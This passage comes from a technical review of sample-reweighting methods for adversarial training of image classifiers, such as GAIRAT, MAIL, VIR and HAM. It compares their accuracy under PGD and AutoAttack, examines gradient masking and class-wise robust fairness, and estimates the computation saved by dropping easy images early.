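GAIRAT is 7 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but 2.8 points behind when each model is judged by its lowest accuracy. Scaling the logits weakened the attack against the other two models, so their lowest accuracies came from the attack without scaling.

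The comparison is imperfect because the unscaled figures come from the papers that introduced each method. Hitaj and colleagues also retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone, since the published model, which scored 59% under AutoAttack, had used additional images. But a 10-point drop from one multiplication is far too large for these differences to explain.

### How the size of the logits misleads an attack

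The gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of pulls towards the wrong classes:

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ · (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y), summed over every wrong class i

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, zᵢ is a wrong class's logit and pᵢ is that class's probability. With two classes there is only one pull, so changing the scale of the logits can't reverse it. The cat-or-dog classifier used earlier therefore needs a third class to show the problem.

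Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by an amount s, anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15. The picture shows a cat, and the logits are 0.5 for cat, 0.4 + s for dog and −3s for truck. Raising the pixel by more than 0.1 makes the model classify the picture as a dog. Lowering the pixel raises the truck logit quickly, but only to 0.45 at s = −0.15, which is still below the cat logit of 0.5.

| Quantity at s = 0 | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
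|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat, dog, truck | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 5, 4, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |
| Pull towards dog | +0.36 | +2.68 |
| Pull towards truck | −0.72 | −0.15 |
| Total gradient | −0.36 | +2.53 |
| What PGD does | Lowers the pixel and fails | Raises the pixel and succeeds |

With the original logits, the probabilities are so even that truck strongly influences the attack's direction, although the attack can't change the prediction to truck. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives nearly all the influence to dog, the closest rival. The predicted class doesn't change because the largest logit stays the largest.

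The toy example also shows why a longer attack may not help. With the original logits, the gradient points downwards everywhere inside the budget, so a thousand tiny steps end at the same edge of the budget as a few large ones, and the attack fails there. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

They instead say that larger logits restore a stronger gradient. That can't fully explain the result, because PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so a stronger gradient in the same direction would produce the same step. They also cite an experiment by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, but that model had the opposite problem. Its logits were so large that the correct class's probability rounded to 1 and most of the gradient rounded to exactly zero. Croce and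 Hein fixed the attack by dividing the logits, whereas GAIRAT's had to be multiplied, so a gradient that points the wrong way seems the more likely explanation.

Other defences have a related fault. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the attacker's goal into two parts: lowering the correct logit and raising the highest wrong one. In some models, the first part dominates the gradient and leads the attack away from a change that would have worked. The paper's attack pursues each part separately before combining them. For 6 of 17 adversarially trained models, it brought measured robustness more than 2 points lower than the best single attack did.

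### What AutoAttack adds

Hitaj and colleagues had to search for the right multiplier, and another model might need a different one. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid that kind of tuning. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, returning to the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a scale-invariant loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, that is all of them.
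- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries to the model and uses no gradients.

The scale-invariant loss is the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, it is:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the toy cat, this loss equals −(0.5 − 0.4)/(0.5 − 0) = −0.2. Multiplying all logits by 10 gives −(5 − 4)/(5 − 0), which is still −0.2. In both cases, an attack that increases this loss raises the pixel value and finds an input that the model classifies as a dog.

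Wang and colleagues' tests of a GAIRAT-trained ResNet-18 help to separate the effect of an attack's steps from that of its loss. The model scored 54.81% under 100-step PGD and 50.95% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, so better steps lowered its score by about 4 points. It scored 39.86% under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which maximises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Under the full AutoAttack it scored 33.35%, compared with 44.90% for ordinary adversarial training.

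Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and it lowered the accuracy of 13 of them by over 10 points. They described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Square Attack is a useful safeguard here because it doesn't compute gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out.

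### Local reweighting: training against two attacks

In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) blamed GAIRAT's weakness on weights that suit only one attack. They found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2, where the average is 1. GAIRAT gives those images little weight because they withstand PGD, but they may be vulnerable to another attack. The 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW.

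Their remedy makes a PGD version and a CW version of every image and weights each by how badly that attack hurts the model. The loss for one image is:

w₁ · L(PGD version) + w₂ · L(CW version) + max(0, C − w₁ − w₂) · L(clean image)

Each weight is 2 · √(1 − V). For PGD, V is the correct class's probability. For CW, V is the probability gap that MAIL uses. The last term sets a minimum, C, so that no image drops out completely. One variant uses the PGD version of the image in that term instead of the clean one.

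Gao and colleagues call this local because it reweights the versions of each image, not the images themselves. Hard images still count for more in practice. In the earlier toy example, the cat that the model misclassifies before any attack gets 2.8 times the total weight of the safe cat, compared with over 20,000 times under GAIRAT.

On ResNet-18, local reweighting raised accuracy from 51.16% to 53.01% under PGD and from 49.74% to 50.49% under CW. Under AutoAttack, it scored 48.60%, against 48.57% for ordinary adversarial training and 32.57% for GAIRAT. The method therefore avoids GAIRAT's large drop in accuracy, but its gains are confined to the two attacks used in training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the AutoAttack improvement is minor and suggest simulating more attacks during training.

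Their own tests give that advice little support. Without the minimum weight, training on PGD alone gave 47.72% under AutoAttack, CW alone 47.81%, and both together 47.80%. Adding the minimum raised the result to 48.60% with clean images and 48.90% with PGD versions. Fakorede and colleagues also found that their own minimum weight helped against AutoAttack. But it's odd that the minimum mattered so much here. With C set to 0.1, the published formula applies it only to images whose correct class keeps a probability of about 99.9% under attack, and there can't be many of those.

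GAIRAT's formula also did badly against CW when Gao and colleagues used CW to generate the training images, so a mismatch between the training and test attacks can't explain that result.

### Easy images lose their safety margin

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) offer a different diagnosis in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. They measured each training image's logit margin, the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. Ordinary adversarial training produced two clusters, one of hard images with margins near zero and one of easy images with large margins. GAIRAT, MAIL and two related methods produced a single cluster near zero. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, these methods made the easy images less robust without making the hard ones more robust.

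A simplified calculation suggests why. Kanai and colleagues let training move one image's logits directly, ignoring that images share a network. With cross-entropy, the margin eventually grows like the logarithm of weight × training time. Doubling an image's weight therefore adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to its margin, while cutting a weight to a thousandth takes away 6.9. Extreme weights can reduce the margins of easy images far more than they increase those of hard ones.

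Margins also depend on the scale of the logits, so a small margin indicates fragility only if it is small compared with how far an attack can move the logits. But small logits also produce the even probabilities that made PGD fail in the toy example. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since lost margins would explain why GAIRAT's true robustness is low, and masking would explain why PGD failed to reveal it.

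Kanai and colleagues leave the weights of hard images unchanged but use a different loss for them. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and in the simplified calculation it eventually doubles the margin regardless of the weights. They report that their method does better against AutoAttack than ordinary adversarial training, GAIRAT and MAIL, which suggests that attention to hard images can help if it doesn't come at the expense of easy ones.

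### Gains under PGD and under AutoAttack

The next table compares each weighting method on CIFAR-10 with the baseline from the same paper. AT stands for ordinary adversarial training. The PGD attack used 100 steps against MAIL and VIR, and 20 against doubly robust reweighting. Only the models in the last two VIR rows were trained with extra data, 20 million images from a generative model.

| Method and baseline | Network | PGD accuracy, % | AutoAttack accuracy, % |
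|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL vs AT | ResNet-18 | 48.91 → 55.25 (+6.34) | 44.90 → 44.22 (−0.68) |
| MAIL vs AT | WRN-32-10 | 49.43 → 58.86 (+9.43) | 48.46 → 47.10 (−1.36) |
| MAIL-TRADES vs TRADES | ResNet-18 | 52.66 → 53.68 (+1.02) | 48.10 → 50.60 (+2.50) |
| MAIL-TRADES vs TRADES | WRN-32-10 | 54.88 → 57.40 (+2.52) | 53.40 → 53.90 (+0.50) |
| VIR vs AT | ResNet-18 | 51.58 → 56.42 (+4.84) | 47.92 → 48.21 (+0.29) |
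| VIR vs AT | WRN-34-10 | 54.45 → 59.82 (+5.37) | 51.90 → 51.94 (+0.04) |
| VIR-TRADES vs TRADES | ResNet-18 | 52.07 → 54.86 (+2.79) | 48.32 → 51.03 (+2.71) |
| VIR-TRADES vs TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 54.81 → 57.56 (+2.75) | 53.09 → 54.55 (+1.46) |
| VIR vs AT, extra data | WRN-28-10 | 66.23 → 67.98 (+1.75) | 62.42 → 62.95 (+0.53) |
| VIR-TRADES vs TRADES, extra data | WRN-28-10 | 65.74 → 67.23 (+1.49) | 63.03 → 64.31 (+1.28) |
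| Doubly robust vs AT, best version | ResNet-18 | 49.29 → 57.65 (+8.36) | 45.22 → 45.58 (+0.36) |
| Doubly robust vs AT, PGD version | ResNet-18 | 49.29 → 58.71 (+9.42) | 45.22 → 44.41 (−0.81) |

Nearly all of the gain over ordinary adversarial training disappears under AutoAttack. Without extra data, the methods add 5 to 9 points under PGD, but the change under AutoAttack is between −1.4 and +0.4 points. VIR's gain of 0.29 points on ResNet-18 is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation across runs, 0.35. A third version of doubly robust reweighting, which uses the Adam optimiser for the attack, also scored below its baseline.

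Results on other datasets are slightly better. VIR gained 6.8 points under PGD on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 3.5 on CIFAR-100, but nothing under AutoAttack on either. Sow and colleagues' doubly robust reweighting did gain 2 to 3 points under AutoAttack on SVHN and 1 to 2 on STL10, a small set of larger photographs. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, their method fell slightly below the baseline.

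The TRADES versions do better, but reweighting may not account for all of the improvement. TRADES multiplies its stability penalty by a number that trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. Fakorede and colleagues set this multiplier to 4 for plain TRADES on ResNet-18 and to 5 for VIR-TRADES. VIR-TRADES then multiplies the penalty again by weights of at least 1.6, without rescaling them. Once reweighting begins, the combined multiplier is therefore at least 8 for every image, twice the baseline's.

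One of their tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They cut the part of the weight that varies between images to an eighth of its usual size. At that size, the weights for the earlier toy cats would all lie between 1.60 and 1.62. This version still reached 50.08% under AutoAttack, so about two thirds of the 2.71-point gain came with nearly equal weights. A fair test would give plain TRADES the same stronger penalty.

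MAIL does rescale its weights, so its 2.50-point gain on ResNet-18 is better evidence for reweighting. But MAIL also lost 2.2 points on clean images, and its gain shrank to half a point on the larger network.

Comparing results across papers is even riskier. Fakorede and colleagues probably copied their PGD and AutoAttack figures for MAIL from Wang and colleagues, since the figures match to the second decimal place even though the two papers' wide networks differ in depth. Sow and colleagues report clean and PGD accuracy for GAIRAT identical to Wang and colleagues', but an AutoAttack score of 41.10% instead of 33.35%.

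### Which weighting rules mask gradients?

A gap between PGD and AutoAttack shows that PGD overstated a model's robustness, but it doesn't show why. Better evidence comes from black-box attacks, which see only the model's outputs. They have less to work with than PGD and should normally do less damage. If they do more, the gradients are probably misleading PGD. Fakorede and colleagues ran this check on WRN-34-10:

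| Method | PGD, 100 steps | Square Attack (black-box) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 54.45% | 60.12% | 51.90% |
| GAIRAT | 57.09% | 51.97% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 58.86% | 58.34% | 47.10% |
| VIR | 59.82% | 60.51% | 51.94% |
| VIR-TRADES | 57.56% | 59.73% | 54.55% |

GAIRAT's gains clearly do not hold up under stronger attacks, which, together with the scaling attack, is strong evidence of gradient masking. MAIL is borderline, and the comparison is unreliable if its PGD figure comes from a different network. VIR's gains narrowly hold up, but its accuracy still falls by 8 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 2.6 for ordinary adversarial training.

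Doubly robust reweighting has a gap of 12 to 14 points on CIFAR-10, as large as MAIL's. Sow and colleagues didn't report separate black-box or logit-scaling tests, so it's unclear whether the method masks gradients. Masking wouldn't be surprising, because the method's weights grow exponentially with the loss.

Results for VIR's two components suggest that weighting by low confidence causes the loss under AutoAttack. Weighting only by low confidence on the clean image raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 51.58% to 54.50%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%. This component most resembles GAIRAT and MAIL, which showed the same pattern. Weighting only by how much the attack changed the predictions left both accuracies almost unchanged.

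Masking can take other forms too. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that MART, an earlier method that treats misclassified images separately, loses accuracy sharply as the attack grows from 10 to 500 steps. In contrast, a longer attack barely affected GAIRAT.

AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes, but researchers don't treat it as conclusive. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It also cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients with some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty strengths, which matters here because the most durable gains are in the TRADES versions. VIR-TRADES did hold up in one further test, where an ensemble built on Ma and colleagues' attack lowered its accuracy only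 from 51.03% to 50.89% on ResNet-18 and from 54.55% to 54.14% on WRN-34-10.

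## How does hard adversarial example mining choose and weight its examples?

GAIRAT gives easy images so little weight that they barely affect training, but it still runs the full attack on each one. Hard adversarial example mining (HAM) discards easy images partway through the attack. Lin and colleagues released HAM as a preprint in 2023 and published an expanded version in an IEEE security journal in 2025. Their main aim was robust fairness, and shorter training time was a second benefit.

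### Dropping images after three steps

For each batch of images, HAM works like this:

1. Take M steps of PGD on every image. On CIFAR-10, M is 3 and the full attack has K = 10 steps.
2. Check the model's predictions. If the model still classifies an image correctly, count it as easy and leave it out of this update.
3. Finish the attack on the remaining images.
4. Weight each remaining image by how sharply its logits changed during the attack, then update the network.

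The method drops an image for only one update. In the next epoch, it runs the first three steps on that image again and returns it to training if the model has become worse at classifying it.

The toy cat-or-dog classifier shows which images survive the selection. Lin and colleagues set each attack step to a quarter of the perturbation budget, so a budget of 0.1 means steps of 0.025. This batch has five pictures of cats:

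| Cat | Picture | Margin | Prediction after 3 steps | Prediction after the full attack | HAM's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.3 | Dog | Dog | Keep |
| Very near the boundary | (0.55, 0.5) | 0.025 | Dog | Dog | Keep |
| Beaten at the third step | (0.6, 0.475) | 0.0625 | Dog | Dog | Keep |
| Beaten at the fourth step | (0.65, 0.47) | 0.09 | Cat | Dog | Drop |
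| Safe | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.35 | Cat | Cat | Drop |

HAM's hard images can include some that are far from the decision boundary, such as the cat at (0.2, 0.8), which is well on the wrong side. If that picture is really a mislabelled dog, dropping other images makes the problem slightly worse, because the picture's share of the total loss, with equal weights, rises from 54% across all five cats to 63% across the three that HAM keeps.

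HAM also drops the cat at (0.65, 0.47), although the full attack fools the model. Three steps can use only three quarters of the attack budget, so an image that withstands them gets no further training in that epoch, even though the test attack will use the full budget. Lin and colleagues counted 53.6% of the CIFAR-10 training images as easy, and found that about a quarter of the images that withstood three steps were misclassified after a later step. If both figures describe the same model, HAM was dropping images that a full attack would have beaten, amounting to about 13% of the training set.

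### Weighting the images that remain

HAM's weight for a hard image is:

w = sigmoid(z + λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z + λ)))

Here z is the largest change in the logits between two successive attack steps:

z = max over steps j of Σ_c | f_c(xʲ⁺¹) − f_c(xʲ) |

The function f_c gives the logit of class c, and xʲ is the picture after j steps. The sum includes the logit changes for all classes, regardless of whether each logit rose or fell.

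On the toy classifier, every step lowers the cat logit by 0.1 and raises the dog logit by 0.1. So z is 0.2 for all three remaining cats, and with λ = 0 they all get a weight of 0.55. The cat far on the wrong side of the boundary gets the same weight as the one beside it, because z measures how steeply the model's scores change, not the distance to the boundary.

A deep network's output changes more sharply around some pictures than others. The next table uses invented values of z for the same cats to show how the formula behaves in that case.

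| Cat | z | Weight, λ = 0 | Share of batch, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = −2 | Share of batch, λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 0.4 | 0.60 | 25.8% | 0.17 | 13.9% |
| Very near the boundary | 3.0 | 0.95 | 41.1% | 0.73 | 60.5% |
| Beaten at the third step | 1.2 | 0.77 | 33.1% | 0.31 | 25.6% |
| Beaten at the fourth step | not needed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Safe | not needed | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

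Because z is a sum of absolute values, it can't be negative. With λ = 0, the weights of the remaining images therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, so no image can count more than twice as much as another. For any λ, the largest possible ratio between two weights is 1 + e^(−λ), which is 8.4 at λ = −2 and only 1.1 at λ = 2. GAIRAT's ratios reached about 20,000 on similar cats. Neither version of the HAM paper gives the value of λ, but unless it was well below zero, HAM mostly drops images and weights the rest only mildly.

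Lin and colleagues chose z because an image whose logits jump in a single step is vulnerable even to a one-step attack. They decided against weighting by loss because a hard image already has a large loss, and adding a large weight could make the model overfit it. This worry is reasonable, since the first cat's loss under attack is already 3.1 times the second cat's, and weights proportional to loss would raise the ratio to 9.8.

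But HAM only avoids adding to the imbalance, since it keeps the first cat and still counts its large loss. The measure also depends on details that have little to do with vulnerability. For example, doubling all of a model's logits doubles z without changing any predictions.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for 120 epochs. They cut the learning rate at epochs 60, 90 and 110 and switched HAM on after epoch 50. Starting HAM at the beginning made training unstable, while starting it anywhere between epochs 40 and 60 worked well. They tested the model against PGD with 20 steps and a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

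| Error on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | HAM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, average | 15.38% | 17.06% | +1.68 |
| Clean, worst class | 33.00% | 28.90% | −4.10 |
| Boundary, average | 41.24% | 30.99% | −10.25 |
| Boundary, worst class | 57.90% | 35.30% | −22.60 |
| Robust, average | 56.62% | 48.05% | −8.57 |
| Robust, worst class | 85.50% | 64.20% | −21.30 |

The worst class gains far more than the average. Under attack, the baseline model correctly classifies only about one in seven images of the worst class, and HAM raises that to more than one in three. Most of the improvement comes from images that the model classifies correctly when clean, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on attacks. Clean accuracy falls by 1.7 points on average. This drop is easier to see in the preprint, because the journal version's main table leaves out clean error.

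### Other datasets and rival methods

The journal version compares HAM with methods that try to even out robustness by treating whole classes differently. Two of the strongest are balance adversarial training (BAT) and class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), from *CFA* (2023). In the table, the class gap is the difference in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes, and AT is ordinary adversarial training. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

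| Dataset | Method | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 56.62% | 85.50% | 51.20 |
| | BAT | 49.84% | 75.90% | 50.80 |
| | CFA | 44.10% | 66.40% | 44.90 |
| | HAM | 48.05% | 64.20% | 30.90 |
| SVHN | AT | 49.13% | 65.90% | 31.81 |
| | BAT | 34.28% | 57.40% | 46.11 |
| | CFA | 44.70% | 60.78% | 37.42 |
| | HAM | 38.33% | 47.04% | 32.93 |
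| Imagenette | AT | 64.48% | 79.23% | 40.00 |
| | BAT | 63.85% | 88.08% | 51.67 |
| | CFA | 66.33% | 84.48% | 29.30 |
| | HAM | 60.99% | 73.03% | 36.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 79.40% | 100% | 73.00 |
| | BAT | 77.10% | 100% | 71.00 |
| | CFA | 80.10% | 100% | 67.00 |
| | HAM | 77.00% | 99% | 75.00 |

HAM has the lowest worst-class error in the table on every dataset, but not always the lowest average error. CFA's average error is about 4 points lower than HAM's on CIFAR-10, and BAT's is about 4 points lower on SVHN.

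On CIFAR-10, HAM's class gap is 14 points smaller than CFA's, mainly because HAM's best class is less robust. Subtracting each method's gap from its worst-class error gives a best-class error of 33.3% for HAM and 21.5% for CFA. HAM's worst class is only 2.2 points better than CFA's.

HAM's lead over fair robust learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues proposed, depends on which FRL result it is compared with. HAM's worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10 is 64.2%. The journal version lists only one FRL result, 80.1%, which gives HAM a lead of about 16 points. The preprint tested four FRL variants, and the best reached 72.8%, which reduces the lead to about 9 points. Xu and colleagues reported 69.5% for the same architecture, which reduces it to about 5.

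HAM performs worst on CIFAR-100. Its worst-class error of 99% means that the model correctly classified one of that class's 100 test images under attack, and its class gap is the largest in the table. Lin and colleagues suggest that 500 training images per class may be too few for a method that discards data. For this dataset, they also gave some weight to clean images.

HAM can be added to other forms of adversarial training. Adding it to MART, which treats misclassified images separately, cut the worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10 from 75.5% to 51.0%. Adding it to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training, cut the error from 75.3% to 50.6%. These are the paper's most impressive results, but Lin and colleagues give only worst-class errors for the combinations, so the effect on average robustness and clean accuracy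 is unknown.

### Do easy images cause the unfairness?

Lin and colleagues argue that training on easy images interferes with learning hard ones. Classes such as cars have many easy images, ordinary adversarial training keeps fitting them, and their gradients conflict with those of the hard images. Dropping the easy images should therefore let the network improve on harder classes such as cats and deer.

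The first piece of evidence is a chart in which classes with more easy images also have higher robust accuracy. This is nearly true by definition, because an image counts as easy if it withstands 3 steps and as robust if it withstands the whole attack. A class with many robust images will therefore nearly always have many easy ones, so the correlation would appear whether or not easy images did any harm.

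The chart may not show easy images. The preprint contains what looks like the same chart, but describes it as the share of over-confident images, on which the model is more confident after the attack than before. That share was 27.7% for airplanes, 23.3% for cars, 4.1% for cats and 3.3% for deer. The share of easy images should be much higher, because it can hardly be lower than a class's robust accuracy, which is about 66% for the baseline's best class.

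Lin and colleagues also measured the conflict directly by computing the cosine similarity between the gradients of easy and hard images. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The average over all pairs was −0.1105, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees, so the gradients are on average closer to perpendicular than to opposite.

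Some of that conflict could come from the mix of classes. If a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 10%, the cosine between two images' gradients on the logits is 1 when they have the same label and −1/9 (about −0.11) when they don't, however hard either image is. These values would average out to zero if the easy and hard groups had the same balance of classes. But cars are overrepresented among the easy images and cats among the hard ones, so more of the pairs have different labels. Comparing easy and hard images within one class would be a better test, but Lin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

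The dropping experiments are more informative. Lin and colleagues dropped a fixed share of the over-confident images in one experiment and dropped images at random in another. The table shows the worst-class robust error on CIFAR-10.

| Share dropped | Dropping over-confident images | Dropping random images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
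| 40% | not reported | 83.5% |

The journal version cites the middle column as evidence that dropping easy images improves fairness, but at drop rates of 20% and 30%, dropping images at random did slightly better. The preprint concluded only that dropping over-confident images doesn't necessarily hurt.

Random dropping never brought the worst-class error below 83.5%, compared with HAM's 64.2%, and on SVHN it left the error at 64.8% or more, compared with 47.0%. The comparison isn't exact, since HAM drops more than 40% of the images and also weights the rest. Still, the random results barely improve as the share of dropped images rises, so training on less data can't alone explain HAM's effect on the worst class.

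The reverse experiment points the same way for fairness, but not for average robustness. Lin and colleagues turned the rule around and dropped the hard images:

| Training method | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.62% | 85.50% |
| Dropping hard images | 52.94% | 83.90% |
| HAM | 48.05% | 64.20% |

Dropping the hard images improves on the baseline by 3.7 points on average and 1.6 points for the worst class, compared with 8.6 and 21.3 points for HAM. The paper presents this as confirmation, because HAM does better. But if keeping the hard images fully explained HAM's average gain, removing them should have made the model worse than the baseline. Since removing them improved it, something else seems to have been wrong with the baseline.

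### Had the baseline already overfitted?

The likely cause is robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in adversarial training. Lin and colleagues don't say which epoch's model they scored, but in a separate comparison they report that ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 43.50% under a 120-epoch schedule. That is an error of 56.50%, almost the same as the baseline's 56.62%, which suggests that the baseline model was taken from the end of training.

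By then the model's robustness had probably fallen well below its peak. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training and stopped early, using 1,000 held-out training images to decide when. Their robust error was 46.9%, slightly lower than HAM's 48.05%. Their test attack had 10 steps instead of 20, which makes their error look a little too low, but probably not by enough to matter. HAM's average robustness is therefore about what early stopping achieves without reweighting.

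The baseline that Xu and colleagues used, on the same architecture, had almost the same average robust error as that of Lin and colleagues.

An independent experiment suggests how HAM might prevent overfitting. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed training images according to their loss under attack. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed the low-loss images but remained when they removed the high-loss ones. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate fell. HAM starts ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, so it would begin dropping such images as soon as they became easy.

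This supports part of Lin and colleagues' explanation, since easy images do seem to cause harm late in training. But Yu and colleagues advise against simply removing them, because robust models need a lot of data. HAM's weak result on CIFAR-100 is consistent with that warning.

Early stopping probably can't explain most of the gain in fairness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, trained several methods on the same architecture and reported the best results for each. Ordinary adversarial training still averaged 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 12.9% on its worst class.

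### How much do the weights add?

In the experiment with the 43.50% baseline, dropping easy images accounted for about five sixths of HAM's improvement. Dropping them without weighting the rest raised average robust accuracy to 50.53%, and adding the weights raised it another 1.4 points to 51.95%.

That contribution is small, but plausible for weights that may differ by no more than a factor of two. Lin and colleagues don't report the worst-class error for dropping alone, so the weights could matter more for fairness than for the average, or hardly at all. It's also unclear whether z measures vulnerability well, since they didn't test it against other ways of weighting the same images.

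### What 20-step PGD leaves unknown

Every robustness figure that Lin and colleagues give for HAM comes from PGD, with no results for AutoAttack or any black-box attack. After GAIRAT, this is a serious gap, and it is wider for the worst class than for the average. Zhang and colleagues, in their fairness study, tested several models on a larger network, WRN-34-10, under both attacks:

| Training method | Worst-class accuracy, 20-step PGD | Worst-class accuracy, AutoAttack | Drop in points |
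|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 29.9% | 24.4% | 5.5 |
| TRADES | 27.1% | 23.2% | 3.9 |
| MART | 32.5% | 22.0% | 10.5 |
| TRADES with AWP | 28.8% | 25.8% | 3.0 |

MART looks fairer than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but less fair under AutoAttack. The combination of MART and HAM is therefore hard to trust, even though its worst-class accuracy of 49.0% under PGD is among the best in Lin and colleagues' tests. Combining HAM with AWP may be more reliable, although the AWP model in this table used TRADES rather than ordinary adversarial training.

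The evidence on HAM itself is mixed. It gives easy images zero weight, whereas VIR and local reweighting both did better against AutoAttack when they gave every image a minimum weight. But HAM gives an image weight again as soon as it fails the three-step test, which should stop easy images from losing all their safety margin. HAM's average PGD accuracy of 52% is also unremarkable, while GAIRAT's was suspiciously high.

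HAM's worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35.8% under PGD. Fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), the class-weighting method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, reached 33.7% under AutoAttack on the same architecture, so HAM would score lower than FAAL if its accuracy dropped by more than 2.1 points under AutoAttack. If it dropped as much as ordinary adversarial training did in the table above, it would be about 30%. Lin and colleagues cite FAAL but don't include it in their comparisons.

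## How much computation does early dropping save?

When HAM drops an image after three attack steps, it skips the remaining seven and the pass that would have updated the network on that image. The total saving depends on how many images HAM drops, which changes during training.

### Counting passes

Ordinary adversarial training takes K + 1 forward and backward passes per image, one for each attack step and one for the update. With early dropping, every image gets M steps. Only the share h that HAM keeps gets the remaining K − M steps and the update, so the average cost per image is:

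M + h · (K − M) + h

With K = 10 and M = 3, this comes to 3 + 8h passes, compared with 11 for ordinary adversarial training. HAM needs three passes even if it drops every image, so it can save at most 8/11 of the computation, or 73%.

In the 2023 preprint, Lin and colleagues describe 53.6% of the CIFAR-10 training images as easy. If these are the images that withstand three steps, HAM keeps the other 46.4%. Each image then takes 6.7 passes on average, a saving of 39%. Checking the predictions after the third step takes an extra forward run for the dropped images, which adds less than 0.2 of a pass to the average.

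On this reading, their other figure, that 75% of the images that withstand three steps also withstand all ten, doesn't affect the cost. But both figures refer to a chart of how many steps the attack needed to succeed on each image, so the 53.6% might instead be the share that withstood all ten. In that case, about 71% would have withstood three steps (0.536/0.75), HAM would keep 29%, and the saving would be 52%. The journal version leaves out both figures, so it doesn't settle the question.

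### What the clock shows

Lin and colleagues timed an epoch on CIFAR-10 using a single GPU. It took 142 seconds with ordinary adversarial training and 78 seconds with HAM. This 45% saving falls between the two predictions. According to the formula, HAM must have dropped about 62% of the images in that epoch, which is plausible if it was a late one, when more images withstand the attack.

The true share may have been higher still, because some of each epoch is not spent on the attack. *TAET* (2025), which covers adversarial training on unbalanced data, reports 54, 85, 208 and 270 seconds per epoch for attacks of 5, 10, 30 and 40 steps. These times lie almost exactly on a straight line, with about 6.2 seconds for each step plus a fixed 23 seconds. Attack time therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the fixed part takes as long as nearly four steps, compared with one step in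 the formula.

Small differences between the HAM timings are weak evidence. Lin and colleagues list MART at 131 seconds, faster than ordinary adversarial training, even though MART also needs the model's predictions on the clean images. Adding HAM to MART cut the time per epoch by 24%, and adding it to AWP cut it by 28%, both well below the 45% saved by HAM alone.

The saving over a whole run is smaller, because HAM starts only after epoch 50 of 120. If the first 50 epochs take the full 142 seconds each and the other 70 take 78, the run takes about 3.5 hours instead of 4.7, a saving of about 26%. This is an estimate, because Lin and colleagues don't report the time for a whole run. The journal version says that HAM cuts "overall" training time by 45%, but its table gives the time for one epoch. If 78 seconds were the average over all 120 epochs, each HAM epoch would have to take 77% less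 time, which is more than the formula allows.

Early stopping at epoch 65, shortly after the first learning rate cut, would also save time. It would shorten the run by 46% and might well match HAM's average robustness, but it would improve the worst class's robustness much less than HAM does.

### Dropping images too soon

A smaller M saves more computation but causes more mistakes. Lin and colleagues tried values from 1 to 7 and found that too few steps hurt the worst class, but the harm was small when M was above 3. This may be because it takes four steps to use the whole budget. They recommend 3 to 5, and used 5 on SVHN.

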